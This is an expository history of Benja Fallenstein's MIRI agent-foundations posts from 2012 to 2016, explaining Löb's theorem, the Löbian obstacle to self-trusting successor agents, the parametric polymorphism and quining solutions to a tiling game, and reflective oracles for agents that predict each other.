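# Benja Fallenstein's posts on agent foundations, 2012–2016

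## The author, the two forums and Löb's theorem

Benja Fallenstein, who also signs as Benya, was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. Between about 2012 and 2016, Fallenstein posted mathematical notes on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, and on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI built for technical research. The notes are about idealised agents, which are programs that pursue a goal and reason by proving theorems or computing exact probabilities, usually with far more computing power than any real machine has. They cover when such an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way, how several agents can predict one another without paradox, and how an agent can make choices by proving things about its own actions.

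Self-reference causes trouble in all of these problems. An agent that reasons about a copy of itself is reasoning about its own reasoning, and twentieth-century logicians found strict limits on such reasoning. Löb's theorem is the limit that matters most for the posts on trust.

### MIRI's research programme

The clearest statement of what the posts were for is MIRI's technical agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, look for problems that researchers can make progress on now, that few others are working on, that bear on safety more than on raw capability, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. Under the heading of reliable agent design they list four topics. Fallenstein's posts contributed to three of them:

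- realistic world-models, where an agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory, where it has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take;
- Vingean reflection, where it has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, without predicting each of its actions.

The remaining topic is logical uncertainty, or how to reason sensibly about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out.

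Soares and Fallenstein use chess to argue for studying agents that nobody could build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer can search that tree, but the description clarified what a practical chess program is approximating. They concede that in many fields application came before theory, and claim only that some of the theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

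### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

Fallenstein's early posts appeared on LessWrong, where this kind of mathematics was never quite on topic. Around November 2014, after an initial push from Vladimir Slepnev, Fallenstein opened a separate site with help from Elliott Jin. Anyone could read it, but only invited members could write. Fallenstein's *Welcome!* (2014) gives MIRI's backlog of results as the main reason for the site. These results were not hard to write up, but they needed so much motivation and context that they made poor stand-alone reports. A forum whose readers already knew the background would avoid this problem. That readership also explains why many of the posts are terse and rely heavily on one another.

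MIRI opened the site to a wider public on 18 March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The LessWrong notice, *New forum for MIRI research*, thanks Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Jin for the code. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory, according to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015). The moderators wanted to let strangers in without lowering the level of discussion, so they set up a system of tiers. An outsider could sign in with a Facebook account and post a link to work published elsewhere, which at first only members could see. One like from a member allowed other members to reply, and two likes made it public. Outsiders who linked to good work of their own could then receive full posting rights.

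The forum lasted about three and a half years under that name. By 2018 its organisers thought it too narrow, because agent foundations was one of several approaches to alignment and researchers with different approaches needed to talk to each other (Arnold, 2018, *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*). The AI Alignment Forum replaced it that October. Habryka (2018) says in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that his team worked with MIRI to import all the old content and forward the old addresses, so Fallenstein's forum posts are now there, under the name Benya_Fallenstein.

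The main dates are these:

- **August 2012.** Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) appears on LessWrong on the 18th and introduces the parametric polymorphism trick, a single proof system that one can read at every level of a hierarchy. The proof has a gap. Fallenstein thanks the commenter vi21maobk9vp and on the 22nd posts a new attempt, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem: my second try*.
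- **2014.** Fallenstein and Soares present a peer-reviewed paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence. It covers a related technique, model polymorphism, according to a MIRI researcher's comments on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.
- **November 2014.** Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), dated the 15th, begins the work that led to reflective oracles.
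- **January 2015.** Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), dated the 25th, gives a new version of those oracles.
- **By March 2015.** *An implementation of modal UDT* is on the forum when it opens to the public. It belongs with two theorems about how well such an agent can do, *An optimality result for modal UDT* and its sequel, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

Alongside the posts, Fallenstein and Soares wrote longer papers on the agenda's topics. The agenda refers readers to a 2014 paper on decision theory and 2015 papers on logical uncertainty and on Vingean reflection.

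### How arithmetic describes proofs

On the day the forum opened, MIRI (2015) released an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, one of the forum's organisers. Newcomers needed the theorem to get far into the posts.

The usual setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. They define addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number.

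None of the axioms is about proofs. Kurt Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and to every finite list of formulas. Whether a list is a valid proof can be checked mechanically, and any mechanical check on numbers can be expressed in the language of arithmetic. So there is a formula that holds of two numbers p and c exactly when p is the code of a PA proof of the formula with code c. "C is provable in PA" then becomes the statement that such a number p exists when c is the code of C. Logicians write this statement □C.

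If PA proves C, then PA also proves □C, because it can verify the proof of C line by line. Someone who believes that PA proves only truths will also readily infer C from □C, but that inference relies on a belief *about* PA. Making the same inference within PA requires the statement □C → C ("if C is provable, then C"), which PA often cannot prove.

If C is "0 = 1", then □C → C amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", because 0 = 1 is false. This is the claim that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this claim unless PA is inconsistent.

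### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem covers every other sentence as well. If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. So PA can prove its own reliability about C only when it can prove C outright, which makes the proof of reliability unnecessary.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is built so that PA proves it equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". (Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists for any C.) Suppose that PA proves □C → C. Then PA proves each of the following:

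1. L ↔ (□L → C). This is how L was chosen.
2. □L → □(□L → C). PA proves that L implies □L → C, and it can prove that provability carries across an implication it has proved.
3. □L → (□□L → □C). This splits the implication inside the box in line 2.
4. □L → □□L. If a proof of L exists, PA can check it, and PA can prove this general fact about itself.
5. □L → □C, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → C, from line 5 and the supposition □C → C.
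7. L, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □L, because PA has just proved L.
9. C, from lines 6 and 8.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff drew a version of this argument as a comic strip. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) adds a puzzle, an apparent proof that 2 = 1. Löb's theorem takes us from □C → C to C, so by the usual rule for turning a derivation into an implication, (□C → C) → C should hold for every C. Elementary logic then gives "if C is not provable, C is true". Since 2 = 1 is not provable, it would follow that 2 = 1.

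The mistake shows up at line 8. If □C → C is assumed rather than proved in PA, then line 7 establishes L only under that assumption. □L means that PA *alone* proves L, so line 8 no longer follows. PA does prove □(□C → C) → □C, which boxes both the supposition and the conclusion. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □C → C, and the mere truth of □C → C is not enough.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it finds a PA proof that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and axioms but runs on faster hardware.

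The agent cannot simply work out everything the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if it could, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. So the agent has to argue in general terms. It can read the successor's program and prove, for any action b:

- if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).

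What it needs in order to approve the successor is:

- if the successor does b, then b is safe.

The missing link is □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the link for a given b only if it already proves that b is safe, even though the link looks trivial to a human reader, since the successor uses the same axioms the agent already relies on. The link therefore adds nothing for actions the agent has checked itself, and the agent cannot prove it for the unchecked actions, which are the reason for building a smarter successor. Adding the link as a new axiom for every b and letting both agents use the enlarged system would not help, because the agent would then need the link for provability in the *enlarged* system, and Löb's theorem applies there too. A system that proved the link about itself for every action would prove every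 action safe, including the ones it can prove dangerous, and so would be inconsistent.

This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent can get past it by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* defines a sequence of systems in which PA(0) is ordinary PA and each PA(n+1) adds the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C" for every C. An agent that uses PA(7) can approve a successor that uses PA(6), which can approve one that uses PA(5). The chain ends at PA(0), and an agent meant to improve itself would lose mathematical strength with each generation.

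Löb's theorem blocks one particular inference, but it does not show that every design for a self-trusting agent must fail. In the first posts, Fallenstein searched for a design that does not need that inference.

### Tiling agents

Fallenstein's 2012 post took the problem from a talk in which Yudkowsky listed open problems in "Friendly AI", his name for AI with reliably good goals, and put this one first. The fuller formulation is in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which they refined at MIRI workshops, the first of them with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. A tiling agent approves building agents like itself, with the same goals, which approve the next ones in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles across a floor. The Löbian obstacle stops the most straightforward proof-based agent from tiling. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round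 it, but they said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle, and they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

Yudkowsky argues for using proofs because risk accumulates over successive rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals are still intact after a thousand rewrites is only about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of that kind every time, while a proof avoids it if its axioms are true, because the same axioms cover every step.

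One commenter on the draft doubted that any of this would matter, arguing that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI and that anyone working on a single one would almost certainly have picked the wrong one. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model is useful because it shows exactly where it fails. Once the logical version existed, for instance, one could say that it fails for probabilistic agents because a probability can fall as evidence comes in, while a theorem stays proved. Soares and Fallenstein later added that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics, citing work by Fallenstein from 2014. Their point is a decent answer to anyone who thinks the obstacle is peculiar to formal proof, but it does much less to address the commenter's main worry that real AI systems might not resemble any of these agents, logical or probabilistic.

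## Trust between agents that use the same logic

### A game about accepting successors

Fallenstein needed a problem small enough to settle exactly, on which the PA(n) hierarchy clearly fails. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* sets one up as a game against Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one, and each round Quirrell shows the source code of a program. There are three possible moves:

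- take the winnings, which ends the game and keeps the score;
- double down, which doubles the score and starts another round, in which the program just shown chooses the move;
- self-destruct, which ends the game and loses everything.

The original player therefore moves only once. After that, every move comes from the program accepted in the round before, and Quirrell will bring about self-destruction if he can. A program is safe to accept only if it never self-destructs, never accepts a program that self-destructs, and so on. Doubling down stands for letting an AI rewrite itself. Real rewrites also require comparing how well the old and new versions would do, which the game deliberately leaves out.

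The obvious player is AI(n), which goes through an extremely long but finite list of theorems of PA(n). If one of them is "this program is safe", it doubles down, and otherwise it takes the winnings. Suppose Quirrell shows AI(6) to AI(7). PA(7) can prove from the source code that AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. PA(7)'s extra axioms imply that those programs are safe, so AI(6) is safe too, and AI(7) doubles down.

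If Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself, AI(7) takes the winnings because of the Löbian obstacle, since PA(7) has no axioms stating that its own proofs are reliable. Even a friendly Quirrell who offers weaker and weaker players must stop at AI(0). AI(0) can accept a program that plain PA can check directly, such as one that always takes the winnings, but not one whose safety depends on the reliability of PA's proofs.

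### One proof system for every level

Fallenstein's solution was to leave the level unspecified. He added a symbol K, standing for some natural number, to the language of arithmetic, and let the player accept a program if it can prove that the program is "safe for K steps", meaning that Quirrell cannot cause self-destruction within K rounds. Because K could be any natural number, a proof about K steps covers every finite number of rounds. The name "parametric polymorphism trick" comes from programming languages in which the same code works for every type of data.

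The first version failed at a substitution step. To show that the player would accept itself, Fallenstein had to get from "the system proves that p is safe for K steps" to "p is safe for K − 1 steps" by replacing K with K − 1 inside the proved sentence. But the substitution function could only insert a definite numeral, such as 12, and K − 1 has no definite value inside the system. The commenter vi21maobk9vp had questioned this step, suspecting that it assumed the system's own consistency. Fallenstein found the actual fault while writing a reply to explain why the step made no such assumption.

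The repaired system, PPT.2, puts the substitution into the axioms. It consists of PA and, for every sentence C, the axiom:

- if K > 0 and PPT.2 proves C, then C⁻,

where C⁻ is C with every K replaced by K − 1. If C is "p is safe for K steps", for instance, C⁻ is "p is safe for K − 1 steps". These axioms refer to the system they belong to, which is exactly what Löb's theorem makes dangerous. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* argues by induction that they are nevertheless true, whichever natural number K stands for:

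1. If K is 0, the condition K > 0 is false, so every new axiom is trivially true.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when K is n. If PPT.2 proves C, then C follows from those axioms, so C is also true when K is n.
3. Now let K be n + 1. Then K − 1 is n, so C⁻ makes the same claim that C made when K was n. That claim is true, and so the axiom holds for n + 1 as well.

True axioms cannot prove a contradiction, so PPT.2 is consistent.

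Marcello Herreshoff spotted an apparent problem with PPT.2. Its axioms include "if K > 0 and PPT.2 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because "0 = 1" contains no K and so stays the same when K is replaced by K − 1. Without the condition K > 0, this axiom would let PPT.2 prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem PPT.2 would then prove 0 = 1. But PPT.2 cannot prove K > 0, because K may be 0, so it cannot remove the condition. Adding "K = 12" as an axiom gives a system that does prove PPT.2 consistent, which is harmless because the new system is different and stronger.

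The trick is limited in that PPT.2 proves no facts of ordinary arithmetic that PA doesn't. If a PPT.2 proof ends in a sentence without K, replacing K with 0 throughout turns it into a proof in PA, because the new axioms become trivial. PPT.2 is therefore stronger than PA only in what it proves about K.

### How the player accepts itself

PPT.2 is still not quite enough, because the player may meet any program and so needs to prove that *for every* p, if the system proves that p is safe for K steps, then p is safe for K − 1 steps. PPT.2 has a separate axiom for each program, and a finite proof can use only finitely many of them. Fallenstein noticed this after posting a summary of the new argument, and added a note to *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* that the axioms did not allow free variables.

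PPT.3 does allow them. Its axioms apply to a formula with a blank in it, such as "_ is safe for K steps", and cover every number that could fill the blank, including the code number of every program. The proof by induction works as before. A player that uses PPT.3 can now reason about its own source code:

1. If the player doubles down on p, then PPT.3 proves "p is safe for K steps". This is how the player works.
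2. If K > 0, it follows from the axiom that p is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. The player never self-destructs on its own turn, and it hands control only to programs that are safe for K − 1 steps. So the player is safe for K steps. (If K is 0, there is nothing to prove.)

PPT.3 can prove all this without simulating the player's enormous search, so the conclusion appears early in the list of theorems and the player doubles down on itself. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it also applies to a successor that searches much further. Unlike the AI(n), these players do not lose strength from one generation to the next.

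This solves the game, but Fallenstein was unsure whether it was more than a hack. The argument leans heavily on counting rounds, and it might not survive the move to an agent that compares expected outcomes. (Letting some answers be random is another way round self-reference, which Fallenstein took up later.)

### Wei Dai's rival solution

Within days Wei Dai, who had originated updateless decision theory (UDT), solved the game another way. Dai used quining, a technique that gives a program access to its own source code. The crudest quining player accepts only exact copies of itself, which is safe but allows no improvement. Dai's player, AI_Q2, is more liberal. In the simplest form to come out of the discussion, it accepts a program p if it can prove two things:

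- p never self-destructs;
- whenever p would double down, AI_Q2 would double down too.

An accepted program then hands control only to programs that AI_Q2 would have accepted, so no later program in the chain can self-destruct either. AI_Q2 never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable, because it only compares p's choices with its own. It accepts faster or shorter versions of itself if it can prove them equivalent.

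Fallenstein doubted that a successor would be much of an improvement if it never did anything its parent would refuse to do. Yudkowsky, who had tried quining with Herreshoff, objected instead that all their attempts had treated "modify myself" as a special kind of action. An AI could also build a copy of itself out of transistors in the outside world. The special treatment would not cover that copy, so the AI would distrust the same reasoning in the copy that it trusted in itself.

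Dai replied that UDT already avoids this. A UDT agent chooses a rule for turning inputs into outputs, assuming that all its copies follow the same rule, so it need not prove separately that a copy will behave well. Yudkowsky answered that this works only when the parent knows exactly what the child will do, which the Vingean principle rules out when the child is smarter.

A later commenter produced a counterexample to that answer. In this version of the game, Quirrell encrypts each program so that decrypting it takes longer every round, and the time limits grow to match. The first program cannot work out what its distant successors will do, but a quining player still succeeds once it has a decryption step. The counterexample seems right to me about foresight, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's first objection, because everything in the game still happens through the one special move of accepting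 a program.

Dai also asked Fallenstein for a problem that the K trick could solve and quining could not, but Fallenstein had no example. A commenter called Giles proposed a further test, which requires a proof that the program survives one step, a proof *that there is a proof* that it survives two, and so on. Fallenstein suspected that this might be equivalent to a version of AI_Q2, and thought it also looked like the parametric polymorphism trick.

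### The thesis advisors

Proofs about proofs came up again at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* starts with an AI that reasons in PA and finds a theorem prover that also uses PA. The AI checks that the prover works. The prover's screen shows a lemma A, meaning that it has just proved A. The AI can establish that A is provable, but it cannot in general infer A from this, so it cannot use the lemma.

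Nik Weaver suggested relaxing the rule for action. The AI may act if PA proves that the action is safe, *or* proves that its safety is provable, *or* proves that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. Suppose the AI can prove that A makes some action safe. It can also prove that A is provable, so it can prove that the action's safety is provable, and under Weaver's rule it may act. (Weaver did not think this simple version sufficient and had a more elaborate one.)

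Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt. A prover might show A whenever it has established A in this looser sense, without showing how many layers of "it is provable that" it used. The AI then knows only that *some* number of layers is enough. Without a specific number, it cannot act, even though the prover reasons just as the AI does.

Fallenstein's parable gives a reason to think the AI is right to refuse. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She has no proof, but she heard it from her thesis advisor, and she has checked that the advisor uses the same system of reasoning as she does and only states what has been proved. The advisor believed an earlier advisor on the same grounds. In this world the past is infinite, and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each has good grounds for trusting the one before, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

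A sound system must rule this out, so something has to decrease along the chain until it reaches someone with an actual proof. In the PA(n) hierarchy, mathematical strength decreases. In Weaver's scheme, the number of layers decreases instead, and every prover can use the same PA. A prover that accepts A because another screen shows A with the number 1584 must display at least 1585, and anyone who follows the chain back 1585 advisors will find whoever proved A. The K in PPT.3, which drops by one with each successor, has much the same role.

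Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that infinite worlds cause all sorts of trouble anyway. Fallenstein's answer was that standard mathematics can describe such worlds, so a proof system has to handle them. If a system includes the axiom "whatever this system proves is true", the story of the advisors can be formalized as a proof that the system is inconsistent.

### Would a real AI meet the obstacle?

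A reader of the parable asked why any of this mattered, since real provers make mistakes and even a tiny chance of error would undermine both the problem and Weaver's solution. Someone on MIRI's side agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, and that the difficulty might then disappear. But they saw no strong reason to expect this, and thought that an AI studying another AI's source code would probably still use deductive logic for that.

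Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, argued the point more forcefully in a public exchange with Fallenstein. He said that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. He also said that software engineers routinely prove things about programs, even though no method works for every program, and that an AI could choose successors that are easy to check.

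Fallenstein replied that the obstacle does not come from programs being too hard to check. Steinhardt would trust the first AI because it accepts only rewrites with a safety proof. The first AI needs the same argument to trust the second, and cannot examine in detail a millionth version built on principles that nobody yet understands. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to improve itself through billions of small changes while keeping its values, Fallenstein thought it would either lose them or stop early for lack of confidence. Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof to get enough confidence in most of those changes, but said that a convincing case to the contrary would be a reason to change position.

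Steinhardt mostly agreed with this account of their disagreement. He thought that human reasoning makes it likely that some other kind of reasoning is safe enough and avoids the problem. Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic was part of the dispute, took a middle position. He argued that people manage to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs are accurate, and that no one has a formal account of how they do it. That is a good reason to study the question, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI will fail without an answer. Fallenstein's case for the stronger claim rests on a guess about how much confidence self-improvement requires.

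### From the posts to a working prover

In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares wrote *Vingean Reflection*, a paper on the wider topic. A list of open problems from that July links back to the parable. The same year, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the idea in software. Their *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* uses higher-order logic (HOL), which several computer proof assistants use.

An outside expert describes the result in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The software builds a copy of HOL inside HOL. It relies on inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. If the inner copy proves a statement by assuming n of them, the outer system can conclude that it is true by assuming n + 1. A self-updating program could in principle go through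 n rounds of checking its successors, with the number of remaining rounds falling by one each time, so n plays the same role as K.

The expert knew of no earlier system that could support such reasoning, stacked to any depth, in a general-purpose computer logic, and called the work "an important milestone". The expert also estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program, and they did not appear to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

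Open Philanthropy's own two advisers were less enthusiastic, mainly because they doubted that the obstacle would arise. One thought the work was a meaningful step and about as promising as other safety proposals. But this adviser expected that probabilistic reasoners would not face the obstacle and that the reliability of real systems would be "ultimately an empirical question". The other rated the work less promising than usual, and thought that if AI systems turned out to be theorem provers, it would be easier to give them enough extra axioms for any finite number of generations or let them improve one component at a time.

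In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI had tried the component approach and quickly found that it did not help. He said a large finite supply of axioms would work in a sense, but would only treat a symptom that MIRI was using to find out what was wrong with existing theories of reasoning. He wanted the people who verify software to develop tools for programs that change themselves, but the aim was not to build AI out of theorem provers. He agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably escape the problem, and noted that humans more or less trust themselves. But he rejected the idea that heuristics make the theory irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either.

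Before the reviews came in, Soares had recorded only a 10 per cent chance that outside reviewers would rate the HOL paper good, so the expert's verdict was better than he expected. Kumar's follow-up project, with money from the Future of Life Institute, was going slowly because HOL needed more development first.

### Later citations

*Working through a small tiling result*, a LessWrong post of May 2025, links to the original Quirrell game. Two 2026 papers on self-improving AI mention this line of work, but neither builds on its results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the HOL paper in a historical chapter, as a possible way for agents to reason about their own reasoning. The current systems in the rest of the survey improve by learning from experience or by revising their prompts, memory and tools, and researchers judge the results mostly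 with benchmarks and other tests. So far, self-improvement of this kind is much closer to what Open Philanthropy's advisers expected than to a chain of proofs.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, come closer to Fallenstein's subject. They study gates, which are programs that decide whether to install a proposed update, and prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about programs that refer to their own code, and doesn't use Löb's theorem or Fallenstein's work. They mention the Löbian obstacle, tiling agents and Vingean reflection in a single sentence on related work, where the Fallenstein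 paper they cite is about decision theory.

Their theorem would not rule out Quirrell's player, which can reject a safe program as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. Moser and colleagues do discuss cautious gates like this, which install an update only when it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate never installs a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. AI(7) shows how serious this limitation can be, because the safe programs it rejects include an exact copy of itself.

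## Reflective oracles and agents that predict each other

### Why perfect prediction breaks down

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use this case in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) to show that computing power alone does not make perfect prediction possible. If the first player is going to play heads and the second can predict it, the second plays tails. But the first can predict that too, and so plays tails. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If the programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move.

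Prediction can fail even when a program only has to predict itself, because it could be written to return the opposite of whatever it predicts. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help, since in general it cannot predict programs that use the oracle themselves.

Game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching Pennies has one such equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2. But game theory starts from an explicit list of the players and treats them as a special kind of thing. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat other players as an ordinary part of the world, like rocks or clouds.

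### The threshold conditions

An oracle machine is a program that may put questions to an outside source of answers, called an oracle. The machines here can also flip coins. A query names a program M and a fraction p, and asks roughly whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every p and every M that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1:

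- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1;
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer randomly, with any odds.

The liar program L queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so L would never return 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so L would always return 1. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be 1/2. L then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

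A program can still use such an oracle to estimate another program's output probability to any desired accuracy, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. But it cannot confirm that the probability is *exactly* p, which it would need to do to contradict the oracle.

### How the posts arrived at this version

According to Jessica Taylor's March 2015 summary in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), Fallenstein began with logic. *Topological truth predicates* proved that there is a truth predicate (a formula that sorts sentences into true and false) that agents could use to predict one another. Paul Christiano suggested in a comment using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program, instead.

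Fallenstein took up the suggestion in *Oracle machines instead of topological truth predicates*, which proved that suitable oracles exist. In this version, the oracle answered 0 about any program that might fail to halt. This complicated the next step, a version of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by simplicity, and many of the programs it considers never halt. *Simplicity priors with reflective oracles* gave such a version, but needed extra machinery to "protect" the queries.

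*Multibit reflective oracles* removed most of that difficulty by letting the oracle answer somewhat arbitrarily when a program might not halt, within limits set by the chance of not halting. The post also extended the oracles to programs that output a stream of bits. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* showed that this extension was unnecessary, since asking the oracle for the probability of each bit given the bits before it gives the same results.

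Others applied the oracles to different problems. Nisan Stiennon used them to write up Christiano's idea for automating philosophy, a thought experiment in which a person can ask themselves questions and get immediate answers, and can ask more questions while answering. Taylor attempted a version of Wei Dai's UDT, but the agent acted as though its decision determined only what its exact copies would do.

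### Why a reflective oracle exists

The general proof starts from an imaginary table. For every query it lists a probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every program a probability that the program returns 1. Fallenstein and colleagues then say what counts as an acceptable revision of the table:

- A program that is about to flip a coin gets the average of the values for the two programs it might turn into. An oracle call works in the same way, with the odds taken from the table.
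- A program that halts with output 0 or 1 gets that output as its value.
- A query gets 1 if the program's value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, *any* value from 0 to 1 is acceptable.

A table that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. If the oracle had to give a strict yes or no at the threshold, its answer for the liar program would jump between 0 and 1 and never take the value 1/2, which consistency requires. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 at the threshold makes 1/2 a possible answer. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a self-consistent table exists.

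This argument gives no way to find the table. Fallenstein and colleagues offer a more practical proof for finite sets of queries where the programs query the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times. The proof turns the queries into a game with one player for each query. Each player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1 to that query, so any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of the game also finds the oracle's answers.

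The game needs extra players because repeated queries get independent answers. In the forum comments, Fallenstein had been torn about this choice. Giving the same answer to a repeated query within a single run was attractively simple, because each query would match exactly one player, but it fitted badly with the intended picture of agents living in a world with probabilistic laws of physics. The paper uses independent answers, and its game has n(2B + 1) players for n queries and at most B calls per program. Some of these players are copies that supply fresh random answers. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against another extra player, which forces it to answer with the right probabilities.

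### An agent built from one query

The paper's agents follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The agent has a model of the world that gives an outcome for each action it might take, 0 or 1, and it assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. It cannot simply run the model many times and average the results, because the world might contain similar agents running models of *it*. Instead, the paper defines a program E that returns 1 with probability

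(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. So the agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action that matches the answer. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 3/4. Then E returns 1 with probability 3/8, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best so far with each new one in turn. Because a choice between two actions takes one query, such an agent always halts, and other agents can safely include it in their models of the world.

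Matching Pennies now has a solution. Heads is action 1, tails is action 0, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player chooses action 1 with probability p, and the second does so with probability q. The first player wins if the coins match, so action 1 wins with probability q and action 0 with probability 1 − q. That player's program E therefore returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which is q. The second player wins if the coins differ, so by the same calculation that player's program returns 1 with probability 1 − p.

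If q is above 1/2, the oracle must tell the first player to choose action 1, so p = 1. Then 1 − p is 0, so the oracle must tell the second player to choose action 0, and q = 0, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming q is below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So q = 1/2, and the oracle can give the second player random answers only if 1 − p is also 1/2. Both players therefore choose each action half the time, although neither is instructed to randomise.

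The general theorem is that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the threshold conditions for their queries. Every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is produced by some reflective oracle.

### Who chooses the equilibrium?

If the second player is also rewarded for matching, the two queried programs return 1 with probabilities q and p. The oracle's conditions then allow three results: both players always choose action 1, both always choose action 0, or both choose at random. They always win in the first two and win half the time in the third. The agents' goals and reasoning don't determine which result occurs. Fallenstein acknowledged this in a comment, saying that the choice of equilibrium gets "outsourced" to the oracle.

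jessicata describes the correspondence between oracles and equilibria as one-to-one, but Fallenstein's comment is more accurate. Many different oracles give the same equilibrium in a particular game, because each of them also settles countless other games.

The theorem therefore explains less than it may seem to about why rational agents reach equilibrium. In these games, the oracle's threshold conditions amount to requiring that every player make a best response. The paper adds a proof that these conditions can always be met, even when the players are programs inside a larger world. It does not explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle, or why they would reach a good equilibrium rather than a bad one.

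### Reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ordinary Solomonoff induction uses only computable hypotheses, but it is not itself computable. Its hypotheses therefore do not include a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor, and its guarantee of accuracy does not apply in such a world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent built on this predictor, has the same problem with worlds that contain another AIXI.

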